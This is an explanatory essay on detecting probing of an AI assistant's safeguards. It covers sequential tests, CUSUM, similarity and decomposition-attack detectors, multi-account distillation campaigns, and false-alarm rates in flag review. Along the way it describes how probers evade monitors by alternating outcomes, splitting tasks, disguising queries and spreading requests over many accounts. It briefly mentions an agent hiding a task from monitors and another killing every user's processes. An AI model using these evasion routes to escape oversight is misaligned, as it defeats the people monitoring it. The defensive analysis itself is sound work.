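| 5 | Look up claim 4418 | Denied | Repeat, skipped | 2.37 |
| 6 | Look up medical claim 6203 | Denied | +2.71 | 5.08 |
| 7 | Search letters on claim 4417 | Allowed | −0.34 | 4.74 |
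| 8 | Export the payroll | Denied | +2.71 | 7.45: alert |

The test's alert comes one line earlier than rule A's. Rule B flagged the same line because of the tool, but the test would have raised the same alert for a third forbidden claim.

Line 5 doesn't count because a repeat adds almost no evidence. Three denials in a row add up to 8.12, which is always enough for a new account.

A typical prober triggers the alert after about 12 requests. The person searching for the payment limit, with half his requests denied, triggers it after about seven on average, before he finishes his search. A normal account reaches the lower threshold after about 17 requests.

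### The test on port scans

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied Wald's sequential test to port scans. Someone scanning a network from outside doesn't know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts to connect fail, whereas ordinary visitors usually connect to servers that exist. Many earlier detectors counted how many addresses an outsider contacted within a fixed time, so a scanner could avoid them by slowing down. A sequential test counts attempts, so the scanner's speed makes no difference.

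Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of an ordinary visitor's connections succeed and 20% of a scanner's. Each failure then adds 1.39 to the score and each success subtracts 1.39. They accepted false-alarm and miss rates of 1% each, which puts the alert threshold at 4.60, so four failures in a row trigger an alert. Only the first connection to each address counts, as with the clerk's repeated lookup.

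In a replay of one day of connection records from each of two research laboratories, the test caught all 129 scanners that the laboratories' existing detector had found. It caught them after about four addresses on average, whereas the existing detector waited for 20. At the larger laboratory, the test also flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless visitors, or 1.2%. Of these, 29 were web crawlers or proxies, which are servers that pass on requests for many people. The insurer could expect similar false alarms from its search crawler and from any account that several people share.

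Other results from the experiment are less reliable. The existing detector had missed many scanners, so Jung and colleagues labelled the remaining visitors themselves by the share of each visitor's connections that failed. The test uses the same information, and they admit that their argument is "nearly circular". The test also flagged nearly 14,000 outside machines as scanners in one day at the larger laboratory, whose blocking system couldn't handle thousands of blocks a day.

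Wald's calculation assumes that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. Jung and colleagues point out that a scanner who alternated between live and dead addresses would move the score up and down forever without reaching either threshold. They think runs of failures, which trigger the alert sooner, are more common in practice. At the insurer, an honest clerk whose permissions are set wrongly can also produce a run of denials.

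### Accounts that fit neither rate

Few real accounts will have a denial rate of exactly 2% or 30%. Suppose safeguards deny 5% of a new clerk's requests because he is still learning which claims belong to his team. His score changes on average by

0.05 × 2.708 − 0.95 × 0.336 = −0.184

per request, so it drifts towards "normal". An account with the usual 2% drifts in the same direction about one and a half times as fast. In fact, any account with a denial rate below about 11% will tend to drift downwards.

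The new clerk still has a higher risk of a false alarm. The 0.1% limit applies only to accounts with a denial rate of 2% or less, and for an account at 5% the chance of an alert can reach 3%. If 200 of the insurer's 2,000 users had that 5% rate, one round of tests could flag up to six of them.

The test also tends to miss probers whose denial rate is below the 11% boundary. If safeguards deny 8% of an account's requests, four times the normal rate, the test will usually classify the account as normal. The insurer could assume a probing rate of 10% instead of 30% to catch such accounts, but the new clerk's score would then hardly drift, and he would have nearly a 40% chance of triggering an alert.

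A test can also cover a range of probing rates at once. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses a test of this kind for safety failures in robots and AI agents. The test limits false alarms even if events aren't independent, as long as the chance of each event, given everything before it, never exceeds the normal rate. It also limits how many extra failures an adaptive adversary can cause before the alarm, and this limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks.

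The same mathematics should work for denials. With 10,000 requests and an alert threshold of about 6.9, a prober could collect roughly 190 more denials than a normal user before triggering an alert. Someone with an 8% denial rate would reach that limit after about 3,100 requests. Detection would be slow, and the test would eventually also flag the new clerk, whose 5% denial rate is also above normal, so the insurer would need a separate baseline for new staff, and probably for each role.

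### Monitoring an account indefinitely

Wald's test stops once it has classified an account, but the clerk's account may stay open for years. Suppose the test classifies the account as normal in January and a thief steals the clerk's password in March. The test has already stopped, so it can't detect the thief. If the insurer instead keeps updating the score, 1,000 normal requests will lower it to about −276, and it would then take 105 denials in a row to trigger an alert.

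Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, had to solve this problem for computers that were harmless until a worm infected them. (A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another.) Their solution was to apply the test backwards, starting with the most recent event, so that good behaviour before the infection wouldn't hide it. They proved that a much simpler calculation triggers alerts at the same moments:

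new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + step)

This calculation has the same form as CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. The score never falls below 0, so however good the clerk's record is, the alert comes at least as early as it would if the test had started with the thief's first request.

A test that never ends will eventually produce a false alarm on any account, so the insurer has to choose an average time between false alarms instead of a false-alarm probability. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a language model can stop reasoning, gives the standard result that a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm.

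The threshold of 6.90 guarantees an average of at least 990 requests between false alerts. At 40,000 requests a day, this would allow up to about 40 false alerts a day, though the true number would be roughly four if denials were independent. To guarantee an average of no more than one a day, the insurer would need a threshold of ln 40,000 = 10.6. Four denials in a row would then trigger an alert, and a typical prober would make about 18 requests before triggering one, instead of 12.

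CUSUM has a privacy advantage because the insurer can update an account's score and then delete the text of the request. To recognise repeats, the insurer also needs to keep a list of the targets the account has tried, but it can store them as hashes.

However, a denial affects the CUSUM score only briefly. It raises the score by 2.71, and nine allowed requests bring it back to 0. A clerk who makes 20 requests a day and tries one forbidden file a week will never come near the threshold. The monthly denial counts described earlier are better for finding him.

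### Measuring how similar the requests are

The tests so far use only the verdicts of safeguards, but the near-copies that a prober leaves in the log are also evidence. Researchers first used similarity between queries to protect image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. An attacker can fool a classifier by changing a picture slightly, but without a copy of the program, he may have to submit thousands of versions to find a change that works.

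Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a detector that looks for the search instead of the finished picture. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures that look alike have similar lists.
2. The detector stores the lists for each user's recent queries.
3. For each new query, it finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from that user and calculates their average distance from the new one.
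4. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger a flag. After a flag, the service closes the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query triggered the flag.

The same method could be applied to text. Suppose the insurer compares each request with the three nearest earlier ones and sets the threshold at 0.20. If the clerk rewords a refused request and the new version lies 0.10, 0.12 and 0.17 from his earlier attempts, the average is 0.13. That is below the threshold, so the detector flags the request whether or not a safeguard refused any of the versions.

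Chen and colleagues tested two existing attacks on a classifier for small pictures. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but one triggered an average of 6,377 flags and the other 288. An attacker who lost an account at each flag would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one misleading picture.

These numbers are almost as high as they could be. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* that the detector has to store 50 queries before it can check the next one, and that it empties its store after each flag. It can therefore flag at most one query in 51. The first attack used about 325,200 queries, so it could trigger at most about 6,376 flags. The small difference comes from rounding.

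Zheng and colleagues found that the detector also worked well against people who try to make a classifier do a different job, such as sorting medical images with a program built for photographs of animals. It was less effective if the attacker first practised on another model and used the real one only for the final adjustments. The outsider who practises on another copy of the insurer's assistant poses the same problem.

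The 0.1% figure is probably too optimistic for real users. Chen and colleagues calculated it for unrelated pictures in random order, but people often send similar requests one after another. A claims clerk may ask whether claim 4417 has been paid, then 4418, then 4419, all in the same words. The insurer would have to set the threshold from its clerks' real logs, and might find that their ordinary work looks more repetitive than probing.

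Other detectors from this period used similar ideas. PRADA examined the distances between a user's queries for signs that someone was trying to copy a model. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), Blacklight computes a set of hashes from small sections of each query and looks for matches among the queries of all users. Unlike Chen's detector, Blacklight doesn't need to know which account sent a query.

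Attackers who knew about these detectors later found ways to make their queries look less alike. Chen and colleagues had tried this against their own detector, and their altered versions of one attack still triggered at least 100 flags on average. But later researchers evaded several detectors of this type, and Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight. Setting a detector to flag queries that are less similar catches more of the disguised ones, but it also flags more harmless ones.

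Lee and colleagues therefore added a second check, which looks for a pattern over time in the classifier's answers. An attacker's queries produce such a pattern because he chooses each one in response to the last answer. The pictures from a security camera are also very similar to each other, but nobody chooses them in response to the classifier. In the team's tests, the detector found up to 100% of attack sequences and flagged at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 42% for another recent detector.

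These tests covered only image classifiers, and 6% would still mean 120 of the insurer's 2,000 users. The idea behind the second check may be more useful than the numbers. A prober's next request often depends on whether the assistant answered the last one, which is usually not true of a clerk moving on to the next claim.

### Reading a user's requests together

A user can also get a forbidden answer without near-copies, by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. The parts may have little in common, so a similarity detector won't find them, and safeguards may allow every one. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports a test on 12 tasks in which a weaker model that failed on its own solved 64% of them by passing disguised parts to a stronger model.

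In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors could recognise such users. They wrote difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that well-protected models refuse and weaker models get wrong. About 1% of the 4,800 candidates they generated passed all the filters, which left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. A weak model then split the questions into harmless-looking parts. For comparison, it also split questions that the protected models answer.

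The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Llama Guard 3, a small model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, had an AUC of only 0.60 when it read the parts one at a time. Training on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76, but a real defender may not have such examples.

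Brown and colleagues then looked at each user's whole history. Their first detector used only the most recent requests, and failed when a user followed harmful requests with enough harmless ones. Their second detector scored every request and kept the user's 30 most suspicious ones in a buffer, however old they were. A language model then read the buffer and classified the user as harmful or not. With the buffer, the AUC of the trained Llama Guard rose from 0.76 to 0.79, and the AUC of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

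Each allowed request lowers Wald's score but doesn't remove anything suspicious from the buffer. Even so, Brown and colleagues found that mixing in many harmless requests raised the false-positive rate considerably. An honest user with a long history may have a similar problem, since the 30 oddest of 4,000 requests will probably look worse than the 30 oddest of 100. The simulated users in the test made at most 400 requests each.

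A detector with an AUC of 0.86 may also miss most harmful users if it has to keep false alarms rare among thousands of harmless ones. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, flagging 0.1% of harmless users would catch only about 6% of harmful ones. The detector could still help decide which of two already suspicious accounts to review first.

*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to the text of a conversation. A model gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1, which the detector converts to log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The detector subtracts the average log-odds for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below 0. Suppose a typical harmless turn scores 0.10, or −2.20 in log-odds, and a user sends five messages that each score 0.25, or −1.10. Each message adds 1.10, so the total after five is about 5.5. With a threshold of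 5, the fifth message triggers an alert, although each scored well below the input check's limit of 0.80.

If the baseline the detector subtracts is exactly the average, the steps in a harmless conversation cancel out over time instead of pulling the total down, so chance alone will eventually push a long conversation over the threshold. Subtracting slightly more than the average would reduce this problem, but real attacks would take longer to detect.

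### Whether the alert comes in time

A detector that recognises an attack after the data has been taken is useful only for the investigation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore measures detection delay, the share of a conversation that passes before a correct alarm. A delay of 0.4 in a ten-step conversation means the alarm came at step four. The average delay includes only the unsafe conversations that a monitor catches, so a monitor that misses all the difficult cases can look fast.

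Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, instead ask whether the first flag falls within a "harm window". The window opens when an agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one of their examples, an agent commits to sending an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

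Their benchmark contains about 6,200 traces covering split-up requests and prompt injection. They tested 17 monitor configurations, some of which judged the content of the conversation and others the agent's actions. Monitors that judged actions had an AUC of 0.95 on split-up requests and 0.99 on prompt injection. Monitors that judged content had an AUC of 0.52 on prompt injection, little better than guessing. This is a good reason for the insurer to give a monitor the tool calls as well as the chat.

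The timing results were much worse. On split-up requests, all the monitors often raised their first flag before or after the harm window, even though the window was typically ten messages long. The high AUC doesn't reflect these errors. When the aim is to detect probing rather than harm, a late flag is still a failure, but an early one may be less of a mistake, since a user who is still testing the system's limits hasn't yet done any harm.

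These figures come from traces in which one language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agents' responses and invented the results of their tool calls, so the traces may be easier to judge than real ones. When Pramod and colleagues measured how many attacks the monitors caught, they allowed the monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless traces. At that rate, an insurer with 2,000 harmless sessions a day could have 200 false flags to review each day.

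Giving a monitor more of the history doesn't necessarily help. Pramod and colleagues cite one experiment in which monitors often did better when they saw less, and another in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. In the second, monitors that simply read more of the history missed the task. The only monitor that caught it kept track of growing suspicion, carrying a judgement forward from one step to the next as CUSUM does.

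A detector that keeps a score or buffer for each user must be able to link requests from the same person. Someone who opens a new account after every few requests starts each time with a score of 0 and an empty buffer. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), if a service can't connect the accounts and can block only a small share of requests, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed.

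## Detecting one campaign spread over many accounts

Suppose a prober opens 100 accounts on an AI service and sends two requests from each. At the illustrative rates used earlier, safeguards deny about 60 of the 200 requests. But even an account with both requests denied scores only 5.42, below the alert threshold of 6.90, so none of the accounts can trigger an alert. If the prober had sent all the requests from one account, the alert would have come after about 12.

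The service's total number of denials would hardly reveal the campaign either. The campaign would add about 56 denials to the daily total of 800 assumed earlier, and chance alone causes a rise of that size about once every six weeks. The total also doesn't show which accounts to examine.

The service therefore needs to treat the 100 accounts as one. It can link them through payment, network and device data, or look for groups of accounts whose requests change in the same way. This is mainly a problem for providers, since each of the insurer's clerks has one account in the staff directory. The insurer has the same problem on its public website if anyone with an email address can register.

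### Linking accounts by payment, network and device

A service usually knows which card paid for an account, which network addresses it uses and what kind of device or program sends its requests. If two accounts share an unusual value, the service can add up their requests as though they came from one person. Here are four accounts with two requests each:

| Account | Payment card | Network address | Denied | Allowed | Score alone |
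|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card 1 | Address 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.37 |
| B | Card 1 | Address 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.37 |
| C | Card 2 | Address 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.37 |
| D | Card 3 | Address 3 | 0 | 2 | −0.67 |

A and B share a card, and B and C share an address, so the service can group all three even though A and C have nothing in common. Their combined score is 7.11, which is enough for an alert.

A shared value is weaker evidence that accounts are linked when many unrelated accounts also share it. Strangers rarely pay with the same card, but an office or a mobile phone company may send thousands of people's traffic through one address. If B and C only work in the same building, the alert is a mistake. A single busy address can also group thousands of unrelated accounts together, so the service should give common values little weight or ignore them.

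Links to accounts the service has already banned are also useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account whose operator logged in through the same proxies as a banned group of accounts. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A baseline for such an account would combine many people's behaviour, and one customer's probing could go unnoticed among the others' requests.

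### Campaigns to copy a model's abilities

The best-documented campaigns spread over many accounts were attempts to copy AI models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy a model's abilities without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 such accounts, or roughly 670 per account. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* notes that none of the companies had responded publicly by publication. Anthropic competes with these companies, and most of the evidence is in logs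 that outsiders can't check.

Anthropic used both remedies. It linked accounts to the companies through network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. The text of the requests also helped reveal the campaigns. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is an ordinary request on its own. Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

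The later campaigns in Anthropic's September report differ in how easy each account was to spot. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. A simple volume limit could flag many of those accounts. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Those requests were also written by real people.

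Each request in the Alibaba campaign also contained the same prompt, which told Claude to write out its reasoning. A provider can search for a prompt like this once it knows the wording. Comparing hashes of whole requests wouldn't find it, because the rest of each request was different.

Some of Alibaba's accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, so few obvious links connected the accounts. When Anthropic banned this pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts and act against all of them together.

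Google has reported a smaller campaign. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, puts it at 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini model, and other reports put it at more than 100,000. These figures don't show how many accounts the campaign used.

The US government has made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. A joint warning that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, describes companies that spread their requests over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point. If one route is blocked, their software automatically switches to another. Some routes run through resellers whose systems hide the user's details, so the provider may have little information with which to link the accounts.

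According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies advise providers to look for:

- accounts that are active day and night without a break
- new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limit
- an unusual balance between subscription use and use through a program
- sudden changes in identifying data
- coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts.

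The first two items on the list also fit a company that has just bought a subscription and left a large job running overnight. Coordinated behaviour is probably the most useful item, but a provider can only check for it by comparing accounts.

### How far this applies to probing

These campaigns aimed to copy a model, so they apply to the probing of safeguards only by analogy. Training a model takes a great many useful answers, but a prober may need only a few dozen refusals, and the person searching for the insurer's payment limit needed ten requests. A campaign to test safeguards could therefore be thousands of times smaller than the ones Anthropic found, and much easier to miss. But probing tends to leave denials in the log, while most requests in a copying campaign can be acceptable.

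The two aims sometimes overlap. Anthropic limits access to the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer, partly to make copying harder. It describes an AI company that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting this reasoning. Safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the company then used the techniques that had worked in a larger campaign. This is probing, and the log would have contained thousands of denials before the main campaign began. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts sent the tests, so the case isn't direct evidence about probing through linked accounts.

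The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to give suspected copiers altered or weaker answers without telling them. The agencies say the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. This is another kind of probing, because it tests whether the provider has noticed the copying.

A White House memo quoted by Lawfare comes closest to describing a campaign that probes a system's defences from many accounts. It says foreign groups use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and that they also use jailbreaking techniques, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. The quoted passage doesn't say whether the groups divided their jailbreak attempts among the accounts.

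### Looking for accounts that move together

If a group has hidden its payment and network data, the provider can analyse only its requests. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how much these reveal. The October 2026 preprint, by a single independent researcher, again concerns copying rather than probing. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed, which makes the results easier to trust.

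The data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each network address as one account, although several people may share an address. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then ran them once, without further changes, on data from 17 later weeks.

To simulate a campaign, Khilar replaced 50 real accounts with 50 invented ones that took their requests from a dataset of maths problems. The invented accounts sent about 1,640 requests a week in total. Each sent about 33, roughly as many as a typical real account, so volume alone wouldn't make it look unusual.

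The detector works in four steps:

1. **It makes a fingerprint of each account.** A neural network converts each request into a list of numbers, as in Chen and colleagues' detector for pictures. The detector then applies a set of random probes. Each probe turns a request into an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on the request's numbers, and the detector adds up the account's arrows. If ten requests are about the same topic, their arrows point in roughly the same direction and the total is nearly 10 long. If the requests are unrelated, the arrows mostly cancel and the total is typically about √10, or 3. The totals from all the probes form the fingerprint.
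2. **It compares the fingerprint with recent traffic.** The detector subtracts the total that the same number of ordinary requests from the previous four weeks would give, and adjusts for their usual variation. An account doesn't stand out just because it asks about a popular topic.
3. **It looks for a group.** The detector compares the fingerprints of all the accounts and selects those that differ from normal traffic in the same direction. One account with many maths problems may belong to a student, but fifty accounts that lean towards the same kind of problem are more suspicious.
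4. **It compares the group with groups from past weeks.** The detector scores how concentrated the group's requests are. It triggers an alert if the score is above the level that only 1% of samples from past weeks exceeded.

The fingerprint's value for a probe *ω* is the sum of e^(−i*ω*·*x*) over the account's requests, where *x* is a request's list of numbers. Because this is a sum, a provider could in principle update it after each request and then delete the request's text, as with CUSUM.

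The fourth step uses whole weeks of real traffic because ordinary users also act together. A homework deadline may send hundreds of students to the same problems. A baseline of normal traffic built from randomly drawn accounts would break up these groups, so the real ones would trigger false alarms. The baseline also has to stay current. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, triggered alerts in 12% of later harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%.

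### What the detector caught

Khilar tested three versions of this detector on the 17 unseen weeks. The ranges below cover all three:

| What the accounts sent | Share of tests with an alert |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, no added campaign | 1.8–1.9% |
| Maths problems from a training dataset, 50 accounts | 86–100% |
| A harmless maths benchmark, 10 accounts | 87–100% |
| A harmless maths benchmark, 3 accounts | 34–93% |
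| Real users' requests chosen at random, 50 accounts | 0% |

The detectors therefore caught undisguised maths campaigns in most weeks, with about twice the intended rate of false alarms. On the earlier data, tests that judged one account at a time caught at most 1% of them. This is good evidence that a group of accounts can be detected even when no single account in it can be.

Detection depended heavily on the campaign's subject, though. In the earlier weeks, one version of the detector caught 93% of maths campaigns and 62% of programming campaigns, but only 1% of campaigns that used a broad mixture of instructions. Campaigns that test safeguards on many subjects at once might look more like the broad mixture. Campaigns with disguised requests were also harder to catch, although in Khilar's experiments those that evaded every detector gained much less from the answers.

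The benchmark results show that the detector finds a shared change of topic, whatever the reason. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for measuring a model's ability, and a company might run one from several accounts before buying a service. In the earlier weeks, such runs triggered alerts 79–80% of the time, about as often as the copying campaigns did. An insurer could cause the same confusion by asking ten employees to try the same list of forbidden requests as an authorised test.

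If a harmless group of accounts behaves exactly like a campaign, no analysis of the requests can tell them apart, so a test that uses only the requests must flag both equally often. Suppose such a group appears in one week out of ten, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. If the test flagged the group more than 10% of the time, those flags alone would cause false alarms in more than 1% of weeks. The test can therefore catch at most 10% of such campaigns. In general, the limit is *α* ÷ *π*, where *α* is the accepted false-alarm rate and *π* is the chance that the harmless group appears in a given week.

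### Small campaigns among many users

The high detection rates come from samples in which the campaign made up an unrealistically large share of accounts. Khilar's 50 accounts were between 14% and 50% of each sample, but they would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts.

When the campaign held 2.5% of accounts or fewer, Khilar found no detector that caught it reliably while keeping false alarms near the intended rate. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first report would fall below that share on a service with more than 960,000 active accounts, even if they were all active at once in a single campaign. WildChat also consists of people chatting, whereas many large customers use programs that send thousands of similar requests, so a provider's real traffic could easily contain more harmless groups than Khilar's data.

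In an experiment with artificially large populations, the detector failed mainly because it picked the wrong accounts. The 50 campaign accounts would still have scored above the threshold if the detector had found them. This suggests that linking accounts and analysing their requests work better together. When Khilar gave the method 30% of a campaign's accounts, it used their fingerprints to recover 96–100% of the campaign. That test also gave the method the campaign's size and a threshold chosen with knowledge of the test data, so a provider should expect worse results. Even so, 15 of 50 accounts linked by a shared payment card could be a good starting point for finding the rest.

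A provider can also test whether accounts are connected by slowing a suspected group's access in randomly chosen weeks. If the group's work then moves to other accounts, those accounts are probably connected to the group. In simulations, this test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged harmless teams with backup accounts 82–98% of the time and took twelve weeks. The slowdowns would also inconvenience any honest customers in the group.

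### How long detection takes

A campaign that is hard to recognise in one week may become clear over several. Khilar applies a standard result from Wald's sequential test, introduced earlier, to estimate the wait:

average number of weeks ≈ ln(1/*α*) ÷ *D*

Here *α* is the accepted chance of a false alarm, and *D* is the average evidence from a week of the campaign, in the same logarithmic units as the clerk's score. A prober with a 30% denial rate adds about 0.58 to that score per request, so with *α* = 0.001 the formula gives 6.9 ÷ 0.58, or the 12 requests calculated earlier.

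With *α* = 0.01, ln(1/*α*) is 4.6. If *D* = 0.5, the average wait is 4.6 ÷ 0.5, or about 9 weeks. If *D* = 0.1, it is about 46 weeks. To relate these example values to a detector's performance, suppose the detector gives only a yes or no each week and raises false alarms in 2% of harmless weeks. Then *D* is about 0.5 if it flags 28% of the campaign's weeks, and about 0.1 if it flags 11%. If it flags 86%, *D* is close to 3 and the average wait is less than two weeks.

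The formula describes the best possible test, which requires knowing exactly how scores behave with and without a campaign. It also assumes that the campaign continues and that each week's score is independent of the others. Khilar's practical version took about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign because it capped the evidence from any one week at about 2.24. Two weeks could therefore provide at most about 4.48, below the 4.6 required.

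A wait of 46 weeks would be far too long for the Alibaba campaign, which Anthropic measured over three months, and someone testing safeguards might finish in an afternoon. The provider can shorten the wait by adding other evidence. If the requests provide 0.1 a week and independent payment data add 0.4, the total is 0.5 and the average wait falls from 46 weeks to 9. Evidence from other companies could also help. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share more information so that they can recognise campaigns spread across all of them.

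## False alarms and the second review of flagged sessions

Suppose an AI provider handles a million sessions a day, and 100 of them involve probing. Its detector flags 90% of the probing sessions and only 0.1% of the others. Even with this low false alarm rate, it produces about 1,000 false flags a day and 90 true ones. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that involve probing, is 90 ÷ 1,090, or about 8%.

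| Probing sessions flagged | Other sessions flagged | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Harmless sessions outnumber probing ones by 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny false-positive rate makes most flags false alarms. Catching every probe would barely improve precision, the share of flagged sessions that are real probes, but cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to 47%.

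The false-positive rate also has to be per session. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of requests and a typical session has 20 of them, it will flag about 2% of harmless sessions, assuming its errors are independent. The provider would then have about 20,000 falsely flagged sessions a day, and precision would be below 1%.

### The base-rate fallacy

Axelsson (2000) made this argument about ordinary computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge a test by its accuracy and ignore how rare its target is. In his medical example, a test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

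Axelsson then imagined a small office network that produces a million audit records a day. He assumed ten records per event and two intrusions a day, so two of the 100,000 daily events were intrusions. If a detector catches 70% of intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, 58% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion.

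He compared this requirement with the few published tests he could find. Several detectors, including all those he classed as anomaly detectors, had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Some others came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted that their results would hold on other networks. He says his assumptions about how often intrusions happen were guesses, but the conclusion holds for any rare event.

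### Tests in which attacks are common

Researchers usually test detectors for AI agents on data with a far higher proportion of attacks than a company would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven such evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Where the test data contained both harmful and harmless examples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of it, and no evaluation varied that share.

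Abbasi and colleagues trained their own detectors to find agents that had followed instructions planted in a tool's output. One had an AUC of 0.879, but if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, its precision would have been 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. A flag multiplies the odds of a hijack by only about four. If hijacks were as rare as the probes in the provider's million sessions, about one flag in 2,500 would be correct.

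Precision at the 2% rate also varied from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions were difficult cases. A company with many security engineers should therefore expect lower precision than one that employs mostly claims clerks, even with the same detector and number of attacks.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its results on agents that fail at their tasks. Its detector's precision was 97–99%, but 144 of the 165 test runs were failures. If only 2% of runs failed, precision would be roughly 9–23%. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid precision-based scores and compare monitors by how many attacks they catch at a fixed false-positive rate.

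### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Few companies have published what happened when people reviewed their flags. Snowflake is an exception. It reviewed 610 sessions that its own detector had flagged among its staff's work with AI agents:

| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as dangerous activity | 21 |
| Possible cases | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

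The precision is 3.4% if only the confirmed cases count, and 8.0% if all the unresolved ones are also real. The upper figure matches the calculation above by coincidence. Most of the harmless sessions involved legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks.

These figures come from the vendor's own staff and reviewers, and nobody outside the company has checked them. Snowflake says they don't represent the detector's accuracy in regular use, partly because the detector selected which sessions people reviewed. For the same reason, they can't show how many dangerous sessions it missed.

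Another account of Snowflake's detector looks much better, but it covers only three flagged people, found among about 12,000 agent traces from engineering staff. Further analysis confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two people were developing software in a way that looked like network scanning. This result counts people instead of sessions, and three flags are too few to estimate precision, because one confirmed case in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%.

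Snowflake did look for missed cases in this second evaluation. Three language models checked every trace, including those the detector had cleared, and people reviewed the traces on which the models disagreed. This could reveal many mistakes, but it would miss a dangerous session that all three models classified as harmless. The system now processes about 18,000 traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36 a day. Snowflake doesn't say how many of those flags are correct.

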